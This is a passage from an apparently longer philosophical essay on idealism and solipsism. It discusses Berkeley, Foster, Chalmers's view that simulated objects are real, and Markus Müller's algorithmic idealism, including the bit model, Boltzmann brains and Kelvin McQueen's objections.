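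Berkeley himself raised another difficulty. If God moves the hands of a watch directly, it is unclear why the watch has gears, or why a watchmaker usually finds something wrong inside when the hands stop. He answered that God, not the gears, moves the hands, but follows a rule connecting the two so that people can learn to make and repair watches. This fits his account of laws, but a realist can explain the same facts more briefly by saying that the gears move the hands.

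The British philosopher John Foster defended a view similar to Berkeley's in *The Case for Idealism* (1982) and *A World for Us* (2008). Foster believed that the physical world exists but consists in the orderly way God arranges human experience. On this view, tables and cats are real because experience follows the pattern it would follow if they were there.

One of Foster's arguments supposes that a hidden space lies behind experience and that two regions of it, each the size of a town, have exchanged roles. Anything that reaches the edge of one region continues from the edge of the other, so a driver heading for the first town arrives in the second region of the hidden space. Every map and measurement would match the driver's experience, and nobody would notice the exchange. Foster thought that the maps would be right about where the towns are, and concluded that physical space would be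 the space observers find, whatever the hidden space was like.

Realists can accept the verdict about the maps without becoming idealists. They can say that a town's location depends on how things interact, including which roads lead to it and how long the drive takes, and that these interactions go on whether or not anyone experiences them. The example shows at most that physical places need not match the places in some deeper space. Foster needed further arguments to show that physical things depend on experience.

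### A simulation with a real cat in it

Chalmers thinks that if Ruth has always lived in a computer simulation, her cat is real. The cat is made of data. It causes her to see a grey patch, walks behind the sofa and gets hungry between meals. If he is right, Ruth can know that there is a cat without first ruling out the simulation.

His view depends on what physical words mean. "Mass", for example, means whatever property makes things hard to accelerate, responds to gravity and normally makes them feel heavy. Philosophers can remove the word from a theory by a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey. If the theory is *T*(mass), they replace it with

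∃*φ* *T*(*φ*)

which means that some property *φ* does everything the theory attributes to mass. Once they have replaced all the physical terms in this way, the theory describes only a structure, a pattern in which certain properties affect one another and people's experience.

A bare pattern would be too easy to find. In the 1920s the mathematician Max Newman and Carnap both noticed that any collection with enough members has some relations that fit it. Chalmers therefore requires the properties to be reasonably natural ones and the connections between them to be causal. He can then argue as follows:

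1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. A full simulation of the ordinary world contains all the structure of that world.
3. So if "there is a cat behind the sofa" is true in the ordinary world, it is also true in the simulation.

The argument covers only claims that something is there, since a simulation also contains extra structure, such as the computer's processor.

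One objection is that a simulated object seems to lack the properties of a real one. Chalmers gives the mass of the Empire State Building as 331 million kilograms, but a perfect simulation of the building might run on circuits that weigh a few grams. He replies that the meaning of "mass" depends on the speaker. For people outside the simulation, it refers to the property that plays the role of mass in their world, and the simulated building doesn't have that property. For people who have always lived inside, it refers to a property of the data. He compares this to heat, which turned out to be the motion of molecules. Likewise, if Ruth found out that she was in a simulation, she would have learned what mass is, and she would be wrong to conclude that nothing has any.

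The same reasoning applies to a demon who keeps track of a whole universe, and to a dream that contains a complete model of one. If wide solipsism is true and Ruth's unconscious mind contains such a model, there is still a cat behind the sofa even though nothing exists except her mind, and she would be wrong to deny that the cat exists.

A narrow solipsist can't say this, because on her view no model exists. Chalmers accepts that Ruth's ordinary beliefs would be false if her experiences were orderly by pure coincidence, but he rejects that possibility because it explains nothing. He therefore needs much less from inference to the best explanation than Vogel does, since he has to show only that some explanation is better than none, not that matter explains more than a computer would. He also admits that a simulation could make some beliefs false. If it modeled only the solar system in detail,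 Ruth would be wrong about distant galaxies, though still right about her cat.

Chalmers finds space the hardest case. Many people feel that they know what it is for something to be square, beyond knowing what causes square-looking experiences. He suggests that the space people imagine may not exist even if physics is right, because in relativity, lengths depend on the observer's motion, and in some theories, space arises from something more basic. People who accept relativity still believe that a person can be six feet tall.

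Vogel disagrees, arguing in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019) that distance obeys necessary truths that other relations need not obey, even if they have all the same causes and effects. Three numbers in a computer may behave as distances do, but if they could have been 2, 3 and 9, which violate the triangle inequality, then on his view they were never distances. Chalmers could answer that the numbers play the role of distances only as long as they obey the inequality. The dispute then depends on whether "distance" means something that in fact obeys the inequality or something that could not have failed to obey it, and people who have never thought about simulations may not have meant either.

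If the stand-in for roundness *is* roundness for people in the simulation, Vogel was comparing two accounts of what round things are made of, and Ruth can believe in balls and dishes whichever account is better. If it isn't, she still needs an argument like Vogel's or Hasan's. Schwitzgebel argues in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk* that computation doesn't require anything spatial, so the computer might not be in space, and space might be only the way things have to appear to us. He thinks people underrate the skeptical consequences of this possibility.

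Chalmers's argument also does not cover other minds. He says that a simulation might contain other people's bodies but no experiences except Ruth's, and that her beliefs about square objects would still be true. Helton, in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, suggests that skepticism about the external world may be two problems, one about knowledge that depends on other minds and one about knowledge that doesn't, which may need different solutions. Ruth could learn from Chalmers that her friend has a body, made of data or of atoms, and still not know whether he feels anything when he stubs his toe.

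## A theory that derives an orderly world from first-person states alone

To do without an external world, a solipsist needs laws that connect her experiences directly, but such laws are hard to state without mentioning objects such as cats and sofas. The physicist Markus Müller has proposed a single law that mentions no objects. Given a person's complete state at one moment, it gives the probabilities of her possible next states. Müller does not assume a physical world, but he has proved that, in a simplified model, people whose states follow this law can come to have experiences just like those of someone who lives in one.

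Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, starts with a dying patient who has arranged for her brain to be scanned and simulated on a computer. She asks her doctor whether she will wake up in the simulation. The doctor says this isn't a real question, because there is a human being now and a computer later, and nothing else to know. Müller thinks the question has an answer, but that physics can't give it because physics describes the world from outside. He therefore builds his theory from the question "What will I experience next?" rather than "What is the world like?"

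### Two postulates

Algorithmic idealism has two postulates:

1. Everything there is to say about a first person at a given moment, including her past and future, depends on her *self state*, which is a pattern of information.
2. She will be in another self state next. Which one is a matter of chance, and each possible state has the probability that an ideal method of induction would give it on the basis of her present state.

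Ruth's self state includes what she is experiencing now and memories she isn't thinking about. It doesn't include the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless she has seen a photograph of them. She has a self state even under anaesthetic, so a narrow solipsist could not accept the first postulate as it stands.

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) write, "You are an unembedded pattern." Many philosophers would agree that a person is a pattern, but they think the pattern belongs to a particular brain in a particular place. In Müller's theory, the patterns are mathematical objects, neither material nor mental, and he doesn't need Berkeley's God to put them in order.

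Induction is normally a way of guessing what will happen in an external world. Müller's theory does not assume such a world, and it treats the inductive probabilities as the actual chances of what an observer will experience next, whether or not anyone calculates them. *Law without law* (Müller 2019) gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, although it is too simple to expect anything.

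### A string of ones

Müller works out his ideas in a simplified version called the bit model. A self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and at each step it gains one more bit. If the string so far is *x*, the chance that the next bit is *b* is

P(*b*|*x*) = P(*xb*) / P(*x*)

Here *xb* is the string *x* followed by *b*, and P(*x*) is roughly the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to a string beginning with *x*. This probability is high if a short program can print such a string. Solomonoff used these probabilities to make predictions, whereas Müller treats them as a law of nature.

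Suppose Ruth's string so far is 1,000 ones. A very short program prints ones forever. A program that prints 1,000 ones and then a 0 also has to specify when to stop, which takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the chance of a 0 is roughly one in a thousand. After a million ones, it is roughly one in a million.

The exact figures depend on the programming language, which also made it hard to say whether solipsism or realism is simpler. Müller accepts that the choice of language is arbitrary, but requires that it stay the same throughout. He counts a claim as a prediction of his theory only if it holds for every general-purpose language, and he concludes that nature may not fix exact probabilities. Most of the predictions that meet this test concern the long run.

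The bit model is also unrealistic because nobody in it ever forgets anything, since each string contains all the earlier ones. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting, and hopes the main results will carry over.

### How a regularity keeps going

Ruth's life contains more complicated regularities than a row of ones. Müller considers any property of a self state that a computer program can check, such as whether the state is typical of life on a planet. Suppose that all Ruth's states so far have had some such property, and that the next one can always have it too. Müller proves that the chance that the next state has the property approaches 1 as the run grows longer. The chance of an exception shrinks so fast that after a long enough run, there will probably never be one.

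In this theory, no outside law sustains the regularity, which may have started by accident. In *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, Müller writes that people "catch" regularities as they would catch a cold.

The theorem seems to imply that incompatible patterns will both continue. If every new bit has been a 1, then the bits also fit an odd pattern in which each is a 1 before some distant step and a 0 after it. Both patterns have held equally long, but they can't both continue past that step. Müller answers that the theorem describes the long run, and that simple regularities become established sooner. Specifying when the odd pattern changes takes extra bits, so when the step arrives, another 1 is still much more likely than a 0.

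### From a law to a world

Separate regularities make up a world only if they fit together. Müller's next theorem is about worlds that a computer could in principle simulate, including worlds whose laws involve chance. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates such a world and picks out one person's self states in it. With probability at least 2⁻ᴷ, Ruth's chances of having each possible experience will approach that person's chances in that world.

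Once this has happened, Ruth can predict her experiences by supposing that she lives there. The program has to keep track of many things she isn't experiencing, such as a brick falling towards her foot. These things affect what she will feel next, so it is useful for her to guess at them. The program also starts in a simple state and produces more complicated ones as it runs, which Müller compares to the universe's development since the Big Bang.

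Müller doesn't think any computer is running the program. In *Mind before matter* (2018), he calls the world that appears in this way a "convenient fiction" for predicting the future.

If Ruth's world and her place in it took 500 bits to describe, the theorem would guarantee a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. There are many other computable worlds she might find herself in, but Müller doesn't know whether she is certain to end up in any of them.

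One of the simplest of these "worlds" contains only noise. Its program, which just copies coin tosses to its output, is extremely short, and Müller uses it as an example of a simple process. If the program were 10 bits long, a person would have at least about a one in a thousand chance of experiencing pure static, like Huemer's random pictures. So the theorem doesn't show that someone with no past should expect cats and sofas. The theory better explains why someone like Ruth, whose state already contains decades of order, will probably have more of it.

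Müller could add that nobody whose experience was random noise would wonder about an external world. But then part of his explanation of order would be that only people with orderly experience ask for an explanation, and a realist or a solipsist could say the same.

### How two people can share a world

So far the theory describes a single person, who might be alone. If the world Ruth seems to live in contains a pattern that encodes her friend's self state, there are two chances that he will see the sun rise tomorrow. One is the chance, under the laws of Ruth's world, that she will find him watching it. The other is his own chance of having that experience, which depends only on his self state.

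Realists assume that the chance of Ruth seeing her friend watch the sunrise equals the chance that he experiences watching it. In Müller's theory the two could differ, so that Ruth would probably see him watch the sunrise while he would probably experience something else. Müller proves that in the bit model, the two chances approach each other as her friend learns more, because his memories contain many traces of the world she sees. Ideal induction from those memories would yield the world's laws, and therefore the same predictions about him. Under the theory, induction also determines what he will experience, so he and Ruth share a world.

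The proof assumes that her friend never dies or forgets anything. Müller also expects the match to fail if her friend's state is much simpler than a description of the world's laws and his place in it. His memory then contains too little to infer by induction what world he is in. Müller first called people whose two chances differ "probabilistic zombies" and later "changelings", after the children that demons were said to leave in place of real ones.

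Müller imagines someone watching Charlie, a complex person in a computer simulation with its own laws. So far, the chances of what Charlie will experience next have been the same whether calculated from her self state or from the simulation. The watcher then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The Charlie on the screen will almost certainly look astonished. But nothing in Charlie's self state made meeting a rabbit likely, so her own chance of meeting one has not changed, and she will probably go on with her ordinary life. The astonished person on the screen may be fully conscious and remember being Charlie, but Charlie was very unlikely to become that person.

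Müller admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. It also shows that sharing a world is a matter of degree in his theory, and that he can't assume Ruth shares a world with someone just because she sees them behave like a person.

### Why the theory is not solipsism

Müller's postulates apply to every self state, not just Ruth's. All possible self states exist as mathematical objects, so he calls his theory "maximally non-solipsistic". He thinks there is no exact answer to how many people exist, because only self states and the chances between them are fundamental. When the two chances match, Ruth can say somebody is "really at home" in the friend she sees.

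The matching chances give her a better reason to believe in her friend than the existence of his pattern does. If every possible pattern exists, so do the self states of people she has only imagined. The match connects her friend's life with the man on her sofa, which the existence of the pattern alone does not do. Whether he feels anything is a further question. Müller thinks that if a self state is conscious, this is a fact about the pattern itself, but he leaves it to others to explain which patterns are conscious and why.

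Ruth could also accept Müller's law and say that it governs the only chain of self states that exists, her own. Müller considers the idea of one mind taking an endless random walk through the states, and asks what it would even mean to say that there is only one. He grants that physics would still make sense if everybody around an observer were a probabilistic zombie, though he finds the thought terrifying. So the law itself doesn't refute solipsism. But to remain a solipsist, Ruth has to add that the law applies only to her, and nothing in the mathematics supports that restriction.

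### Brains that form by chance

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist, wrote their 2026 paper with Müller so that neither would waste time attacking a view the other didn't hold. They agreed in advance that the collaboration would succeed if Müller either found a new and convincing answer to an objection or conceded that his theory needed new ideas or revisions. Their main test case was the Boltzmann brain.

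A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from drifting matter, with false memories. It usually falls apart almost at once. Any one Boltzmann brain is extremely unlikely to form, but in a universe that lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, so many would form that they would vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and some would have exactly Ruth's memories.

If Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be any of the brains that match hers, she should conclude that she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But if she is one, her memories of learning physics are false, and she has lost her reason for believing that all those brains exist. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this kind of reasoning cognitively unstable. Some cosmologists go further and reject any theory of the universe that predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

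To make the problem precise, Müller imagines one person on a planet and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in the same self state. It seems that the person should expect something bizarre to happen next, because the Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber her. Müller holds that she is the pattern all these brains share, rather than any one of them. Asking which brain she is would be like asking whether the number five is really the fingers of the left hand or the right.

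She can still ask whether her next experience will be an ordinary one or the kind a Boltzmann brain would have. In Müller's theory the answer depends on her self state and not on how many brains share it. He argues that the ordinary experience is far more likely, because of what it would take for a program to produce her memories:

- A program can follow the person on the planet, whose memories came from an orderly history. It can be short because simple laws produced that history.
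- A program can search the universe for brains by some simple rule. It can also be short, but the chance that the brain it finds has her memories is minuscule.
- A program can search for a brain with exactly her memories. It will find one, but it has to contain a full description of those memories, so it is enormously long.

If Müller is right, cosmologists can't reject a theory just because it predicts many Boltzmann brains.

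A realist can get this result without accepting the whole theory. Müller points out that physics gives only the number of brains, and that people need a further principle to get from that number to what they should expect. A realist could replace the principle that all matching brains are equally likely with one that favors orderly continuations, and still believe that Ruth has a brain in a particular place. Müller would say that his law explains why orderly continuations are more likely, while the realist's principle is only advice about what to believe.

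### What the probabilities are about

McQueen's first objection concerns the second postulate, which gives the chance that "you" will move from one state to another. He asks what this "you" is, and borrows two possible answers from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

The first answer is that selves exist in addition to the self states and jump from one to the next. A state then has no self until one arrives. McQueen thinks this has absurd consequences. If Ruth's friend jumped into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain while she was talking to him, it is unclear who she would then be talking to. If surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, the person would have about a 50 percent chance of becoming each patient, and the other patient would have no self. There would also be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains requires that selves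 cannot be counted.

The second answer is that a self is just a series of states that belong together. Parfit could say that the states of one life belong together partly because they are continuous in space and time, but Müller's states are not in space or time. Psychological similarity doesn't single out a series either, because several possible states could continue Ruth's present one. In one she reads the next sentence of a book, in another she rereads the last sentence, and in another she throws the book down.

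McQueen also considers using the probabilities to join the states, so that a self always follows the most likely path. But then nothing improbable could happen to anyone, and there would be no single most likely path after the brain operation.

Müller replies that his theory needs only self states. He compares its probabilities to those of quantum theory, which physicists use successfully although they still disagree about what the probabilities mean. He treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question and doesn't try to define "me" in other terms.

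Müller illustrates this with Alice, who is copied repeatedly, so that after n rounds there are 2ⁿ people who remember being her, or 1,024 after ten rounds. All of them are conscious, and there is no fact in the world about which one Alice became. The probabilities describe what she should expect beforehand. Some of the copies will see very unusual things and conclude that the theory is wrong, but he says that Alice was unlikely to become one of them, just as someone who has won the lottery was unlikely to win.

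The lottery comparison leaves McQueen's question open. A lottery has one winner, while all 1,024 copies exist and remember being Alice. If being Alice consists only in having a certain pattern, it is hard to see why she would be more likely to end up as one copy than as another. The comparison with quantum theory is also imperfect. Physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times and compare the results with the predicted probabilities, but nobody can collect such statistics on what people experience after being copied, since every copy will say it was the one who woke up. Both authors agree that Müller can't yet appeal to practical success as quantum physicists can, and that he has to explain the probabilities more clearly.

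### Whether a Boltzmann brain would show its surroundings

Müller's solution assumes that a Boltzmann brain can be in the same self state as an ordinary person. McQueen's second objection is that this may not be possible, because a self state contains more than conscious experience. The insect's state includes nerve signals that show it is at the edge of the table, even if it doesn't notice them. Similarly, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might already register the chaos around it. Ideal induction would then predict that the brain is about to disintegrate, and the strange experience would no longer be improbable. McQueen thinks it would be arbitrary to leave this information out of the self state just to solve the problem. He adds that Ruth's own state might contain it, for all she knows.

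Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains carry no information about their surroundings. In a highly disordered system, you can learn almost nothing about one part from another. A Boltzmann brain and the gas around it came together at random, so the brain's state, conscious or not, is almost certainly unrelated to what will hit it next. An ordinary brain contains a great deal of information about its environment because it developed in contact with an orderly one.

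If nothing in Ruth's state helps to predict her next 100 bits, a program can only list them, which gives any particular series a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ such series, so this alone doesn't make chaos unlikely. Müller acknowledges that this is only the intuition behind his argument. The exact question is whether one short program could plausibly produce both Ruth's memories and what comes next. A program that produces life on a planet and then suddenly switches to noise has to specify when the change comes, as does the program that prints 1,000 ones and then a 0.

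This is a good answer to the claim that Boltzmann brains would usually foresee their own end, but it doesn't settle what Ruth should believe when she knows only the conscious part of her state. Müller grants that an unconscious part could in principle make her future very different from what she expects, as it would for a brain in a vat whose captors are about to tell it the truth. He says that every theory with observers has to allow for such cases.

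McQueen and Müller judge their collaboration a success. They don't think either postulate has to change, but they call both of McQueen's objections valid and agree that Müller has to say more about what the probabilities mean and how people should form expectations when they don't know their whole self state. They trace part of the dispute to their professions, since a physicist mainly wants a theory that gives the right predictions, while a philosopher also wants to know what it implies about the world. They leave readers to decide whether Müller has met the objections.

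### Whether the law is itself something external

Müller's law weakens one step of the argument from regularity, the claim that orderly experience would be surprising if only Ruth's mind existed. Under his law, the 10,000-bit record from the earlier example has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ or more, because a 500-bit program reproduces it. A realist who starts by giving the same law of physics a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ gets roughly the same probability for the record. So if Ruth adopts Müller's law, the order in her experience gives her hardly any evidence for realism.

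She then has to say why this law should hold rather than an equally simple one that makes every new bit a coin toss. Müller gives two main reasons. Induction has worked well in science, so it is natural to extend it to cases where physics gives no answer. And the probabilities come from the mathematics of computation, without any arbitrary facts about a particular world. The first reason relies on the success of science, and so on the order that the law is meant to explain. The second leaves it unclear why the mathematics of computation should determine what anybody experiences. Realists also have basic laws they can't explain, but they don't usually claim to have shown why there are laws at all.

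Ruth didn't make the law, and she can't change it. If an external world is anything that exists besides her own mind, then in accepting the law she may be accepting part of one. Müller says the law acts on a self state without depending on anything external to it, but this doesn't show that the law is part of the self state.

The answer depends on what laws are. If a law only summarizes what happens, as some philosophers think, then Ruth's law adds nothing to her experiences. But Müller's law is hard to see as a summary of Ruth's life, because many different sets of chances could have produced her one series of experiences. Müller regards the chances as objective facts, so they must hold because of something more than what she actually experiences. Like the sunlight that Locke could not help seeing, they limit her experience regardless of what she wants.

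Ruth can reply that this makes solipsism too easy to refute. By the same standard, the fact that 2,837 is prime would refute it, since she didn't make that true either. When she says that only her mind exists, she means there are no other minds and no other things that change or act, which is compatible with arithmetic. This is a reasonable way to understand solipsism, but it allows an outside law to explain her experience, so she can no longer say her mind accounts for all of it.

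The law would be an odd external world, because it can't be hungry as a cat can or choose a move as a chess opponent can. When Ruth loses at chess, the short programs that fit her experience have to work out her opponent's moves, but according to Müller those programs exist only as mathematics. Deutsch would say that anything so complex and autonomous is real. Chalmers requires a structure whose parts cause things to happen, and it isn't obvious that a program nobody runs has such parts. Müller thinks it is consistent to treat events in the apparent world as causes of what people experience, even though that world follows from the law about their states. He calls this a "strange loop" in which mind and matter each give rise to the other. If that is enough for causation, there is a cat behind Ruth's sofa. Otherwise, the order in her experience has an explanation that involves neither a cat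 nor a demon, and defenders of the argument from regularity have to show that an external thing explains it better than a law does.
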